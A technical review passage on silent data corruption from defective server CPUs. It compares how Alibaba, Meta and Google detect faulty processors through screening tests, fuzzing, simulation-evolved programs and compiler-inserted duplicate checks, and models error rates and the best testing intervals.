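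On six of the 27 processors, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature, so each additional degree multiplied the rate by roughly the same factor. If 5 degrees doubled the rate, for instance, 10 degrees would quadruple it. The researchers plotted the logarithm of the error rate against temperature and got approximately a straight line, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.92 in the three examples they show.

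Some errors occurred only above a minimum temperature. One processor, which idled at about 45°C, failed a certain test only above 59°C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Its normal range extended well beyond 59°C. Across the sample, errors with higher minimum temperatures also tended to occur less often once the processor was hot enough, with a correlation of −0.83.

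To screen for the worst cases, an operator would have to keep every processor hot for a long time, which can damage healthy chips. Alibaba's researchers instead designed Farron, a protection system that limits the temperature of processors while they work.

The researchers think that heavy use of a defective instruction triggers errors, as heat does. To separate the two effects, they kept the temperature almost constant by running heavy work on cores they were not testing. The error rate still increased when the faulty processor was busier. Vavelidou and colleagues, who analysed 100 defective servers, dispute this view, along with some of the earlier surveys' conclusions about inputs and faulty units.

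### Why a defect rate is not a rate of wrong results

Gizopoulos points out that operators have counted defective chips, not wrong results. The two numbers can differ enormously. Google's median defective CPU made about one error in seven weeks of checking. At Alibaba, half of the failing combinations produced more than one error a minute, over 70,000 times that rate.

The Alibaba figure covers only tests that had already exposed a fault in the processor being tested. Google's covers a large number of tests, many of which may never trigger a given defect. Real workloads could resemble either case. For example, a faulty arctangent instruction affects only programs that calculate arctangents, and is most dangerous to those that do so constantly.

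If 1,000 of a fleet's million processors are defective, and each defective one makes errors at Google's median rate, the fleet produces about 20 wrong outputs a day. But a single processor that makes one error a minute produces 1,440 a day. A few chips with unsuitable workloads could therefore cause most of a fleet's wrong results, and neither the defect rate nor the median error rate would show this.

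Google has made one measurement closer to real use, but for AI accelerators rather than CPUs. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training jobs on defective chips, covering 1% of the running time. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, close to the 820,000 for CPUs under test.

### Estimating wrong results by simulation

*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) combines Meta's defect data with computer simulations to estimate how the rate of wrong results differs between CPUs. The researchers, from the University of Athens and Meta, modelled five CPU designs in gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail.

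An ordinary gem5 simulation treats an addition as a single step, so there is no circuit in which to place a fault. The team replaced such steps with models of the individual logic gates in adders and multipliers. They then studied each arithmetic unit as follows:

1. They ran a program on the simulated processor without a fault and saved the output.
2. They picked a gate at random and forced its output to be always 0 or always 1, which engineers call a stuck-at fault.
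3. They ran the program again and recorded whether it crashed, gave the correct output or finished with a wrong one.
4. They repeated this for 3,000 faults in each unit and for 30 programs, including sorting, compression, image processing and linear algebra.

These simulations give the probability that a fault in a certain unit silently corrupts a certain program. The researchers convert it to a rate with the following formula:

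**Corrupted runs in time t = (t / T) × P(corruption) × P(faulty unit)**

Here T is the time one run takes, P(corruption) is the probability from the simulations, and P(faulty unit) is the chance that a defective core has its fault in that unit. In an invented example, a run takes 10 seconds, a fault in the multiplier corrupts 5% of runs, and 20% of defective cores have a faulty multiplier. A defective core would complete 360 runs in an hour, and multiplier faults would corrupt 360 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 3.6 of them on average.

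The team averages over programs, adds the contributions of all the arithmetic units and multiplies the result by the number of defective cores in the fleet. The differences in defect rates between CPU models come from Meta's surveys of hundreds of thousands of CPUs over six years. Meta keeps the actual rates confidential, so the study can show that one CPU produces more wrong results than another, but not how many either produces in a day.

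Defect rates can mislead. Meta's data covered four of the five designs, of which CPU E had the highest defect rate. CPU B's rate was 22% lower, but it had an estimated 19% more corrupted runs than CPU E because it has more of the units whose errors tend to reach a program's output.

Vector units caused several orders of magnitude more silent corruption than ordinary integer adders. Programs use integer adders to calculate memory addresses and control loops, so an error there often causes a crash. The result of a vector calculation usually goes straight into the program's data. Meta also found far more errors in vector units when it tested real CPUs. Its test programs were designed to stress particular units, so this finding supports the ranking of the units more than the predictions for everyday work.

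### What the simulated faults leave out

Chatzopoulos and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit because their simulated defects are always active, while real ones are often intermittent. That limit may not hold for every unit. When a faulty integer adder caused silent corruption in their simulations, the affected instructions had gone wrong between once in 31,000 and once in a million times. Adders that made errors more often tended to crash the program. A real fault that appears only occasionally could therefore cause more silent corruption than a permanent one, because the program runs long enough to produce an answer.

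The study also covers only arithmetic units, on the reasoning that most faults in control circuits will cause crashes and that error-correcting codes usually protect caches. But eight of Alibaba's 27 processors had defects in cache coherence or transactional memory, which the simulations do not include. The control fault that Vavelidou and colleagues simulated also produced a wrong multiplication without a crash.

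Where defects occur is also uncertain. The researchers assume that every gate is equally likely to be faulty, so a multiplier with 30 times as many gates as an adder has 30 times the chance of a defect. This is a sensible assumption when manufacturers publish no better data, but part of the difference between units follows directly from it. Ageing or a weakness in a particular design could concentrate faults elsewhere.

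The exact layout of the circuits seems to matter less. Manufacturers keep their layouts secret, so the team used the same generic circuits for all five CPUs. The probability of silent corruption hardly changed across three common types of multiplier. The team did not report this comparison for the vector and floating-point units, which contribute most of the estimated errors.

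## Field results from screening fleets in operation

A defective processor usually looks healthy, so operators have to search for it. The main method is screening, which means running test programs with known answers on every machine and removing the machines that return wrong results. The results at Google, Meta and Alibaba depended heavily on when they tested and for how long.

### When operators test

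*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that a server goes through before entering service at Meta. The company that assembles the racks tests them for a few days to a week. After delivery, Meta runs test applications for a few hours to a couple of days before it gives the machines any real work.

Testing used to end there, and operators relied on error logs to reveal later faults. But a silent fault leaves nothing in the logs, and it can develop at any time. In one experiment, Meta's engineers ran the same sequence of calculations on a device once a day. The results were correct for six months, and then the device failed.

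Google also tests before and after deployment. Mitra and colleagues show how the company found the defective machines of one widely used server type:

| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine's first real work | 479 | 12% |
| Tests after deployment | 1,099 | 29% |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks inside important services | 393 | 10% |

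Some tests after deployment run online, using spare computing time on lightly loaded machines. Others run offline, either after Google has drained the machine (moved its work elsewhere) or while it is out of service for another repair, such as fixing a broken fan.

Each row includes only the machines that the methods above it missed, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. Crash analysis might have found many of the same machines if Google had used it first. The total also includes defects that cause only crashes, which favours crash analysis. Even so, Google's tests found only 41% of the defective machines, so an operator that relied on similar tests alone could miss a large share.

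### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production. Meta drains a machine before upgrading its firmware or operating system, reinstalling software or making a repair. Fleetscanner then runs tests that take minutes and compares the results with known answers. A machine that passes returns to production, and one that fails goes to a quarantine pool, where engineers investigate the fault and use it to improve the tests.

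Meta would have drained these machines anyway, so the main overhead is the time the tests take. The disadvantage is the long wait between tests. Meta reported in its 2022 summary of the study that Fleetscanner tested each machine every 180 days on average, although sensitive services could be tested more often.

Ripple tests machines in production, in bursts lasting up to hundreds of milliseconds, alongside their normal work. Before using it with a new type of workload, Meta measured how much the tests slowed that workload. Ripple reduces its testing when the workload needs more of the machine, and engineers can choose which tests to run and on which cores.

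Dixit and colleagues compared the two systems on a large subset of the defects in one CPU defect family:

| Found by | Share of the defects that either system found |
|---|---|
| Both systems | 70% |
| Fleetscanner only | 23% |
| Ripple only | 7% |

Ripple took no more than 15 days to find the 70% of cases that both methods detected, while Fleetscanner took about six months. Meta states at one point in its summary that only Fleetscanner could detect the other 30%, but the summary's table matches the paper's split, in which 7% were found only by Ripple.

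Fleetscanner can run longer and more disruptive tests, which helps explain its 23%. The researchers attribute Ripple's 7% to its frequent switching between test instructions and live work, which exposes some faults that a long, uninterrupted test does not. They also saw different splits for other types of defects. The percentages exclude defects that both systems missed.

Ripple was faster than Fleetscanner mostly because of its schedule. Fleetscanner had to wait for maintenance and took five to six months to reach nearly the whole fleet. By 2025, Meta had shortened Fleetscanner's cycle to 45 to 60 days, while Ripple covered the fleet in days. If Ripple still needs 15 days to find the defects that both tools detect, it is now three to four times as fast as Fleetscanner, down from about twelve times.

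The shorter cycle also limits the damage. A defect that appears at a random time between two tests stays in service for half the interval on average, if the next test catches it. That is 90 days with a 180-day interval and 23 to 30 days with the newer one.

By 2022, Fleetscanner had run about 68 million tests over about three years. They took 4 billion seconds of machine time, or roughly a minute per test and 110 million seconds a month. Ripple was using nearly the same amount of time, about 100 million seconds a month, to run 2.5 billion tests a month at 40 milliseconds each. Dixit and colleagues conclude that Ripple needs much less test time, but they compare one month of Ripple with about three years of Fleetscanner. One passage in Meta's summary gives the 100 million seconds as Ripple's total to date, which would mean Ripple used far less machine time, but the paper and both tables give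 it as a monthly figure.

### Finding defective cores without running tests

*Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, describes a simple service at Google that lets any application report a suspect core. Reports spread evenly over many cores are probably caused by a software bug, because the same faulty program runs on all of them. If several applications report the same few cores, the hardware is a more likely cause, and Google can quarantine those cores and test them more thoroughly.

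Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for a similar pattern without waiting for applications to report anything. It analyses exceptions, events that interrupt a program, such as an attempt to read memory that does not belong to it. It flags cores where exceptions cluster in a way that suggests a hardware fault. It needs no machine time for tests and does not depend on a particular chip design.

This approach works because many of the defects that silently corrupt data also cause crashes. It can miss a core that only makes small numerical errors, because such a core may never cause an exception. Test programs could still catch that core if they happened to use the faulty circuit in a way that triggers the error.

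Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms testing-based methods by 41% across chip designs, applications and data centres, but its post does not define what the percentage measures. The figure most naturally means that Hardware Sentinel finds 141 defective machines for every 100 that tests find, but it could also mean that its detection rate is 41 percentage points higher, or that it is 41% better on another measure, such as speed.

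The value of the tests also depends on how many of the 100 machines they found were among the 141. If all of them were, the tests would add nothing, but if only half were, an operator that dropped its tests would miss the other 50. At Google, crashes and suspicious events led to 1,886 defective machines per million that its tests had missed, so a large benefit from this kind of analysis is plausible.

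### Farron's attempt to make testing cheaper

Alibaba's standard method is to run all 633 of the manufacturer's test programs every three months. Wang and colleagues report that one round takes 10.55 hours, split equally among the programs, which gives each one minute.

Much of this time is spent on test programs that find no errors. In one production environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 programs never found one. Deleting them would be risky, though, because Wang and colleagues confirmed in their 2024 study that several tens of these programs could detect faults if they ran for longer than is practical in production.

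Farron is designed to use testing time better. It prioritises test programs that have already found errors on the processor being tested, followed by those that have found errors on other processors. The remaining programs run only as time allows. Farron also favours tests of the processor features that the machine's application uses.

Because heat triggers some defects, Farron warms the processor with heavy work before testing and then tests all the cores at once. This makes the processor more likely to get at least as hot during the test as it does in normal work.

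Between tests, Farron limits the temperature. It keeps a record of recent readings and responds to a high one in one of two ways:

- If fewer than half of the recent readings are above the limit, Farron slows the application down until the processor has cooled.
- If at least half are above it, Farron treats the higher temperature as normal for this application and raises the limit. It then allows more time for regular tests, because a hotter processor may trigger more defects.

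The second rule preserves performance but reduces safety somewhat. An application that always runs hot will raise the limit, so the tests provide most of its protection.

When Farron finds a defective core, it tests the processor's other cores with the programs that exposed the fault. If more than two cores are defective, it discards the whole processor. Otherwise, it blocks the defective cores and continues to use the rest.

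In evaluation, a round of tests with Farron took 1.02 hours on average, about a tenth of the standard time, and found a larger share of the known errors. Testing and slowing applications down together took between 0.017% and 0.145% of machine time, compared with 0.488% for the standard method. On one processor, some errors occurred only above 70°C. Farron kept that processor below 60°C, and it produced no errors during hours of simulated work.

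The researchers evaluated Farron on only six faulty processors. Alibaba's existing tests had exposed faults in all six, and Farron uses results from the same tests to prioritise programs. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about whether Farron would detect new kinds of defects, which might appear only in a program that it rarely runs. A few hours of simulated work is also too short to rule out errors that occur once in several weeks.

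### What screening costs

A 10.55-hour round every three months (about 2,160 hours) takes 10.55 / 2,160 = 0.488% of a machine's time. In a fleet of a million machines, that is equivalent to about 4,900 machines running tests full-time, or about 470 if each round takes 1.02 hours.

The standard method takes a lot of machine time for each defect it finds. Alibaba's regular tests found about 35 defective processors per million over 32 months. Testing a million single-processor machines on the three-month schedule would take about 13,000 machine-years over the same period, or roughly 370 machine-years for each defective processor found.

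Meta spends much less time testing each machine than Alibaba does. Dixit and colleagues describe a fleet of millions of machines, so 4 billion seconds of Fleetscanner tests over about three years come to at most a little more than an hour per machine. Alibaba's standard schedule would take about 127 hours per machine over three years. The companies have not published enough data for a fair comparison of how many defects they find per hour of testing.

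Even the longer tests will often miss a processor that rarely makes errors. If errors occurred at random at the rate of Google's median defective CPU, about one error per seven weeks of checking, a 10.55-hour round would have less than a 1% chance of catching an error. Regular rounds are much better at finding processors that make errors every few minutes.

### An illustrative calculation of the best interval

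An operator that tests too often wastes machine time, while one that tests too rarely leaves defective processors in service for longer. A simple model can show how to balance the two. It uses four quantities:

- **T** is the number of hours between rounds of tests.
- **c** is the cost of one round in machine-hours, including any time spent draining the machine.
- **λ** is the chance per hour that a healthy processor becomes defective.
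- **D** is the damage that a defective processor does in each hour of service, expressed as an equivalent number of machine-hours.

Testing costs c/T per machine per hour. If the next round always catches a new defect, the defective processor stays in service for T/2 hours on average, so the expected damage per hour is λ × D × T/2. Adding the two gives:

**Total cost per hour = c/T + λDT/2**

As T increases, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

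**Best T = √(2c / λD)**

Alibaba's regular tests suggest a λ of about 1.5 per billion hours. Nobody has published a value for D, so this example assumes that each hour with a defective processor does as much harm as losing 1,000 machine-hours. The best interval would then be about 156 days for a 10.55-hour test round and 49 days for a 1.02-hour round. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the round's length, so an operator whose rounds become ten times shorter should run them only about three times as often.

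The formula also gives the amount of damage, D, that would justify an existing schedule. Running the 10.55-hour round every three months would be the best choice if D were about 3,000 machine-hours. Including the defects that Alibaba found after reinstalling system software would raise λ almost eightfold, which would lower that figure to about 400 machine-hours.

Real tests do not catch every defect. If each round has a probability q of catching a given defect, finding it takes 1/q rounds on average. The first round comes after T/2 hours on average and each later one after another T, so the average time in service rises to T × (1/q − 1/2). The best interval becomes √(c / (λD(1/q − 1/2))). If q is one half, the best interval in the example falls from 49 days to 28.

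Draining can cancel much of the benefit of a faster test. If draining a machine and returning it to work took two hours, the two kinds of round would take 12.55 and 3.02 machine-hours, so the slower one would take only about four times as long. Fleetscanner largely avoids this lost time by waiting for maintenance, and Ripple avoids it by testing alongside live work.

D is the least certain input because the damage depends on what the processor was doing. One corrupted encryption key could do more damage than months of slightly wrong recommendations. Errors can also do more harm when they arrive together. Wang and colleagues warn that a defective processor keeps making errors while engineers search for the cause, and that these clustered errors can overwhelm protections that could handle isolated ones.

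Removing a faulty processor stops further damage but does not repair the data it has already corrupted. A failed test also does not show which earlier results were wrong, so an operator may have to recheck everything the machine produced since it last passed a test. Even that may not go back far enough, because that test could have missed the defect.

### False alarms and what to do with a condemned processor

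A test can fail because of a memory error rather than a defective processor, and many failures are hard to repeat. When Alibaba's engineers cannot find the cause with reasonable effort, they send the suspect processor to the manufacturer.

Because defects are rare, a detection method with even a low false-alarm rate can flag about as many healthy processors as defective ones. If 1,000 of a fleet's million processors are defective, a method that catches all of them but also flags one in every thousand healthy processors would flag 1,000 defective processors and 999 healthy ones. Quarantining flagged processors gives the operator time to run longer tests before deciding what to do with them.

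A bug in a test program might fail healthy machines everywhere at once, so Meta built safeguards into Ripple to keep a faulty test from disrupting the whole fleet.

Large companies usually withdraw the entire processor or machine, even if only one core is bad. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable while defects are rare. About half of Alibaba's faulty processors had a single defective core, so keeping the healthy cores would save most of the capacity of roughly 180 processors per million. This is small compared with the 4,900 machines' worth of time that the standard tests take. Keeping those cores is also risky, since they may share the fault but make errors too rarely for tests to detect.

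Retiring single cores makes more sense where hardware is difficult to replace, and the researchers give underwater data centres as an example. The operator's scheduling software would then have to handle machines with different numbers of working cores.

Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to vendors for analysis. The vendor developed a test that catches similar defects for 18% of the returned chips, or fewer than 2% of all the defective chips Google detects. For another 10% of the returned chips, the vendor knew what its tests were missing but had not managed to write one that worked. Another 7% were damaged on the way from Google's environment to the vendor's.

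Moving a chip also separates it from the conditions in which it failed. Mitra and colleagues note that vendors often cannot run an operator's full workloads, for logistical, technical or legal reasons. When a system with several chips fails, Google may have to send healthy chips along with the defective one, because it cannot tell which one is faulty.

Meta can use the machines in its quarantine pool to improve its tests. When engineers identify a new failure pattern on one machine, they can use Ripple to check the whole fleet for it within a couple of weeks.

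## Comparing the test programs that screening relies on

A round of screening finds only the defects that its test programs expose. Engineers write some of these programs by hand and use software to generate others, but every test needs a way to recognise a wrong result. Vavelidou and colleagues distinguish four:

- **Stored answers.** The test compares its result with one that engineers obtained in advance.
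- **Comparison between cores.** Several cores do the same calculation and should agree.
- **Reversible calculations.** The test undoes its own work, for example by decrypting what it has encrypted, and should end up with the original data.
- **Repeated instructions.** The test carries out an instruction twice in the same thread and compares the results. Among tests for defective processors, only ITHICA, which Vavelidou's team from Stanford and Google published in May 2026, works this way.

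The first three limit which programs can serve as tests. For instance, a program whose output varies from run to run can't be checked against a stored answer, and many calculations have no inverse.

### Hand-written suites and built-in scans

Alibaba's 633 test programs imitate cloud workloads. Wang and colleagues report that most target a single feature of the processor, such as floating-point arithmetic, branch prediction or the links between cores. The simplest repeat one instruction in a loop, while others call library functions or run parts of applications.

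The 560 programs that found nothing in an environment with tens of thousands of processors may still be good tests. At Alibaba's average defect rate, 30,000 processors would include only about 11 defective ones, so most narrowly targeted tests would have nothing to find. Even more programs found nothing within each chip design, perhaps because chips of the same type or batch share weaknesses.

Alibaba's suite is not public, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other researchers use OpenDCDiag, the open version of the test framework behind Intel's Data Center Diagnostic Tool (DCDiag). It handles routine work such as generating test data, logging failures and repeating tests to isolate a fault, so developers can concentrate on writing new tests. The tests supplied with it include compression, encryption and matrix multiplication (Karystinos, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, *Harpocrates*, 2024).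 An error partway through one of these calculations is very likely to change the final output.

DCDiag runs many of the tests that Intel uses in manufacturing. Intel designed it to identify a faulty processor in less than an hour. It also has a background mode that tests for one second per hour, so an hour of testing would take 150 days.

Intel's In-Field Scan uses scan tests instead of ordinary programs. It tests one core quickly while the others continue running customers' work, whereas DCDiag works best when nothing else is running on the machine. Intel has found that the two tools catch different failures. Scan patterns can reach circuits that a program rarely uses, but a program can create sequences of events that a scan does not.

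### SiliFuzz: random programs from a software stand-in

Fuzzing is a way of testing software with large numbers of partly random inputs. If an input makes the software run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it, makes small random changes to it and tries again. Google would have liked to fuzz the designs of its processors, but manufacturers keep these secret. Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues (2021), in *SiliFuzz*, describe how the company used a stand-in:

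1. They fuzzed two programs: Unicorn, which imitates a processor in software, and XED, which decodes processor instructions. A third program, ifuzz, supplied purely random sequences of valid instructions.
2. They turned each sequence into a "snapshot", which contains the code, the starting contents of registers and memory, and the expected final state. A typical snapshot has less than 100 bytes of code and runs in microseconds.
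3. They ran every snapshot several times on many machines and kept only those that always ended in the same state, on every type of processor that Google used. This removed up to 20% of the snapshots.
4. They replayed the remaining snapshots, about 500,000, on the cores of a large part of Google's fleet. A core that ended in a different state might be defective.

About 45% of the defects that SiliFuzz found had not been identified by any other tool at Google. The SiliFuzz team counted a machine as defective only if the same problem recurred on the same core over several days. This rule prevents false alarms but excludes defects that rarely cause errors. Some machines failed almost immediately, while others took days of testing to produce a single error.

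One defective core calculated the cosine of 1 as 0.5403023043 instead of 0.5403023059. Running certain other instructions first, even in a different program, put the core into a faulty state, and it recovered by itself after a while. A test that calculated a few cosines on a freshly started machine could easily have missed the defect.

Fuzzing Unicorn and XED seems to have helped SiliFuzz find faulty machines that random tests missed. Among the quarantined machines that SiliFuzz identified, 40% failed only on snapshots from Unicorn or XED, 20% failed only on random snapshots from ifuzz, and 40% failed on both. These shares are approximate because the team had mixed the snapshot collections early in the project.

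The method's weakness is that Unicorn imitates what instructions do but not the circuits that carry them out, which is where defects lie. Serebryany and colleagues acknowledge that inputs covering all of an emulator's code guarantee little about the hardware. They also noticed that the defects they found most often affected operations for which Unicorn gives the fuzzer the best feedback, such as floating-point and vector calculations. This pattern may therefore be due to Unicorn as much as to the chips.

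### Harpocrates: programs evolved in a simulator

Harpocrates, from the University of Athens and the chip company AMD, uses a more detailed stand-in for the processor, the gem5 simulator. It evolves test programs for one part of the processor at a time. For the integer registers, Karystinos and colleagues began with 96 random programs of 10,000 instructions each. They scored each program in the simulator, kept the best 16 and made six altered copies of each to form the next round's 96 programs. Each alteration replaced every occurrence of one instruction with another. The scores stopped improving after about 5,000 rounds.

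The score measures coverage, or how thoroughly a program exercises the chosen part. For storage cells, it is the share of time a cell holds a value the program will read again. Suppose a program writes a value at cycle 100, reads it for the last time at cycle 160 and overwrites it at cycle 200. An error in the cell can affect the program only during the first 60 of those 100 cycles, so the cell scores 60%. For an arithmetic unit, the score is the number of input bits the program sends to it, divided by the most it could receive if busy in every cycle.

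These scores are quick to calculate. A round took 13 seconds, while inserting faults to measure directly how many each program detects would have taken hours. The researchers inserted faults only to evaluate the results. In the arithmetic units, these were stuck-at faults (gates fixed at 0 or 1), and a program counted as detecting one if its output changed or it crashed.

| Simulated unit | Best OpenDCDiag program | Best SiliFuzz program | Harpocrates program |
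|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplier | 58% | 87% | 99.5% |
| Floating-point adder | 98.5% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Floating-point multiplier | 58.2% | 0% | 99.7% |

The percentages are the shares of inserted faults that each program detected. Harpocrates was also faster, detecting 99% of the faults in the integer adder within 50,000 clock cycles, while an ordinary benchmark program needed over 11 million cycles to detect as many.

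The table compares single programs, but operators run whole suites. SiliFuzz found several floating-point defects at Google, despite its 0% in the table. Each SiliFuzz program in this comparison contained about 10,000 instructions, a tiny part of Google's collection. For registers and caches, the researchers flipped one random bit at a random moment, which resembles a soft error more than a defect. They argue that a program that detects every such flip would very probably detect permanent faults too, but their best data-cache program detected only about 90% of the flips.

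dblp's *IEEE Micro, Volume 46* (2026), a listing of the magazine's contents, includes a successor called Harpocrates++ by five of the six researchers. It also generates tests automatically to find CPU faults.

### Why high coverage can miss real defects

Karystinos and colleagues found that programs with higher coverage detected more faults, but they measured both coverage and detection in the simulator. Vavelidou and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that either this kind of coverage or SiliFuzz's predicts which real defects a test will find, and they know of no measure that does.

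A simulated fault can be much easier to detect than a real one. For example, if one output bit of an adder is stuck at 0, about half of all random additions will expose the fault, namely the ones where that bit should be 1. Ten random additions have a 99.9% chance of exposing it.

Now suppose that the adder's only fault is a slow path, which fails only when a carry starts at one particular position and passes through the next 40. Both input bits must be 1 at the starting position, which has a chance of 1/4, and exactly one must be 1 at each later position, which has a chance of 1/2. The chance that a random addition triggers the error is 1/4 × (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in 4.4 trillion. At a billion additions a second, the first error would take over an hour on average, even if the core stayed at the right temperature and voltage throughout. A program could keep the adder fully busy and get a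 high coverage score without triggering the fault.

Neither manufacturers nor operators can test every input. An instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds a third has 2¹⁹² possible input combinations, so every test suite tries only a tiny sample. Test designers can include inputs likely to expose defects, such as those that produce long carries, but they have to guess where the defects are.

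### How ITHICA turns ordinary programs into tests

ITHICA adds checks to existing programs, so an operator can test a processor with many kinds of realistic work without predicting where its defects are. If a program multiplies a by b, ITHICA inserts code that repeats the multiplication and compares the two products. It does this while the LLVM compiler translates the program, so it can also add checks to the libraries the program uses. Compilers normally remove repeated calculations, so the researchers had to mark the copies to force the compiler to keep them.

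There are four kinds of check:

| Name | What it checks | Average running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Arith | Repeats calculations and compares the results | 2.22 times |
| Mem | Reads a loaded or stored value again | 1.12 times |
| MemDiv | Does the same, but also forces the core to fetch the value from main memory | 41.63 times |
| Br | Confirms that a conditional jump went to the right place | 1.10 times |

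MemDiv is very slow, but it was the only check that caught one of the faulty servers. On that server, the first two readings of a stored value were correct, but the third, taken after the program emptied the cache, was wrong.

Compilers can insert similar copies to protect programs in normal use, where a single missed error may do harm. ITHICA needs to catch only one error per defective server, so it can check less often. When the researchers compared results at every eighth instruction instead of every one, Arith's running time fell to 1.56 times the original. Among 14 defective servers they studied closely, this less frequent checking still caught every server on which the full version had detected more than one error.

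ITHICA's check, like any that repeats a calculation on the same core, misses an error that both copies make. It can detect a defect only if the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results within moments. This is plausible because the second copy runs in slightly different circumstances. For example, it follows a different instruction, and it may use a different circuit or find its data already in the cache.

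In 31.3% of the errors detected in the 14 servers, only the original instruction gave a wrong answer, and in 44.7% only the copy did. In the other 24.0%, both gave wrong answers, but different ones. In these cases, both instructions probably used the same defective part.

ITHICA cannot detect consistent errors, so its detections can't be used to measure how common they are. Cpu-check, a hand-written Google test suite, provides better evidence because its built-in checks can detect both consistent and inconsistent errors. In the trial, those checks detected errors on 64 servers, and ITHICA's checks detected errors on 58 of them. Most of the defects that cpu-check's built-in checks could find therefore produced inconsistent errors at least some of the time.

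### The trial on 3,000 servers and the 39% figure

The researchers tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined because of customer complaints, failed tests or suspicious crashes. The servers had at least ten processor designs from two manufacturers. Most of the testing used a version of cpu-check with ITHICA's checks added, and each server ran it for 20 to 100 hours. The team also set aside 20 servers with confirmed defects and tested each for over 2,000 hours. Neither cpu-check nor ITHICA detected any error on six of these, leaving 14 servers.

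The modified programs contained both cpu-check's own checks and ITHICA's, and the two caught different servers:

| Caught by | Servers |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of check | 58 |
| ITHICA's checks only | 31 |
| cpu-check's own checks only | 6 |

ITHICA's checks caught 89 servers, 39% more than the 64 caught by cpu-check's. The team then added ITHICA's checks to Fleetbench, a set of common routines from Google's data centres that have no checks of their own. This caught 11 more servers, for a total of 100. On the 58 servers that both kinds of check caught, ITHICA's found the first error about 1.5 times as fast on average.

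The 39% is an improvement over cpu-check's own checks inside the modified programs, as Caroline Trippel, a Stanford researcher on the team, specifies in an abstract for RESIST's tutorial *Resilience against Silent Silicon Threats*. The paper's abstract calls these "baseline industrial checks", which could suggest a comparison with Google's normal screening.

This compares the two kinds of check fairly during identical runs, but it does not show what an operator would gain per hour of testing. ITHICA's extra instructions more than double the running time, so the built-in checks run less than half as often as they would in the original cpu-check. The original might have caught some of the 31 servers if it had run for the same time, but probably not all of them, because it ran for 100 hours on each of the 14 servers and missed at least four that ITHICA caught.

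The trial also included only servers that Google already suspected, so it does not show how many defects ITHICA would find in machines that have passed every other test. Nobody knows how many of the 3,000 servers were defective.

### Which earlier conclusions ITHICA disputes

Vavelidou and colleagues dispute Alibaba's finding that heavy use of a faulty instruction helps to trigger errors. They argue that the surrounding instructions matter more, because most faulty instructions worked correctly in almost all the places they appeared in a program, often failing in less than 1% of them. Vector instructions failed in a larger share of places, but those places were close together and so had similar surrounding instructions.

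There is also disagreement about how much the choice of test inputs matters. When the researchers gave one server the same inputs in every run, the first error sometimes came within seconds and sometimes took nearly an hour. They conclude that choosing the perfect input is neither necessary nor sufficient to expose a defect. That conclusion seems too strong for some chips. One server made 17.9 million errors in an 80-bit multiplication, but on only about 1,330 different inputs, and repeating those inputs reliably reproduced the fault. In SiliFuzz's example of a core that miscalculated cosines, one bit of the input seemed to determine whether the answer was wrong.

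Finally, Vavelidou and colleagues question attempts to identify the faulty part of a chip from the instructions that fail. They criticise SEVI, a 2026 study that tested only vector instructions and identified the vector multiplier as the vulnerable part. In their own trial, 46 servers made errors in vector instructions, but 31 of these also made errors in other kinds of instruction. A test limited to vector instructions would have wrongly suggested that only the vector unit was involved.

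This objection also applies to Alibaba's list of five vulnerable features if readers take it as a list of defective circuits. But the list fits ITHICA's results fairly well as a description of which operations go wrong most often, since floating-point and vector instructions produced 92.9% of the errors. Vavelidou and colleagues accept that their own method cannot locate the faulty circuit either.

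### Why faults between threads escape

Only multithreaded tests can find defects in how a processor keeps shared memory consistent. Alibaba's suite includes such tests, but it missed some faults that appear only when threads compete.

Testing with multiple threads is difficult partly because their steps can occur in so many orders. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and a defect may appear only with one particular order and exact timing. Several outcomes can also be correct, depending on the order in which the threads run, so a test cannot simply compare the result with a stored answer.

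The automatic methods mostly avoid interaction between threads. SiliFuzz's snapshots run in a single thread, and they must always end in the same state, which rules out most competition between threads. Harpocrates generates a single straight sequence of instructions. ITHICA can add checks to programs with several threads, but it doesn't check the instructions that threads use to coordinate, because repeating them would change what the program does. It also cannot safely read a value twice if another thread may change it in between, because a legitimate change would look like an error.

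### Which results can be compared

Vavelidou and colleagues also ran ITHICA and SiliFuzz on the same suspect servers, with an equal number of one-hour runs for each. SiliFuzz caught 42 servers and the ITHICA version of cpu-check caught 71. This is the best available comparison of two test generators on real defects, but the choice of servers may have affected the result. Many of Google's screening tests concentrate on arithmetic, so the quarantined servers probably have an unusually large share of the defects that ITHICA's arithmetic checks are good at finding. But Google also screens its fleet with SiliFuzz, which should have added servers that SiliFuzz can catch.

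The other comparisons are more limited:

| Tests compared | Tested on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ITHICA's checks and cpu-check's own | The same servers and runs | ITHICA slows the built-in checks down |
| SiliFuzz's fuzzed and random snapshots | The same quarantined machines | The collections had partly mixed |
| Harpocrates, SiliFuzz and OpenDCDiag | One simulated processor | No real defects |
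| OpenDCDiag and Alibaba's suite | Alibaba's processors | No count of what each found |
| In-Field Scan and DCDiag | Processors tested by Intel | No count of what each found |

The best-known percentages for these test programs can't be ranked because they measure different things. SiliFuzz's 45% is the share of its findings that were new to Google, ITHICA's 39% is a difference between two counts of servers, and Harpocrates's 99% is a share of simulated faults. Alibaba's results don't provide a comparison either. Karystinos and colleagues write that Alibaba also tests its fleet with SiliFuzz, but Wang and colleagues say they had not had a chance to try it.

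The same-machine results give operators a reason to combine tests. The ITHICA versions of Fleetbench caught seven defective servers that SiliFuzz and both versions of cpu-check missed, although Google did not write Fleetbench to look for defects.

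## Running the computation twice: lockstep hardware and duplicated instructions

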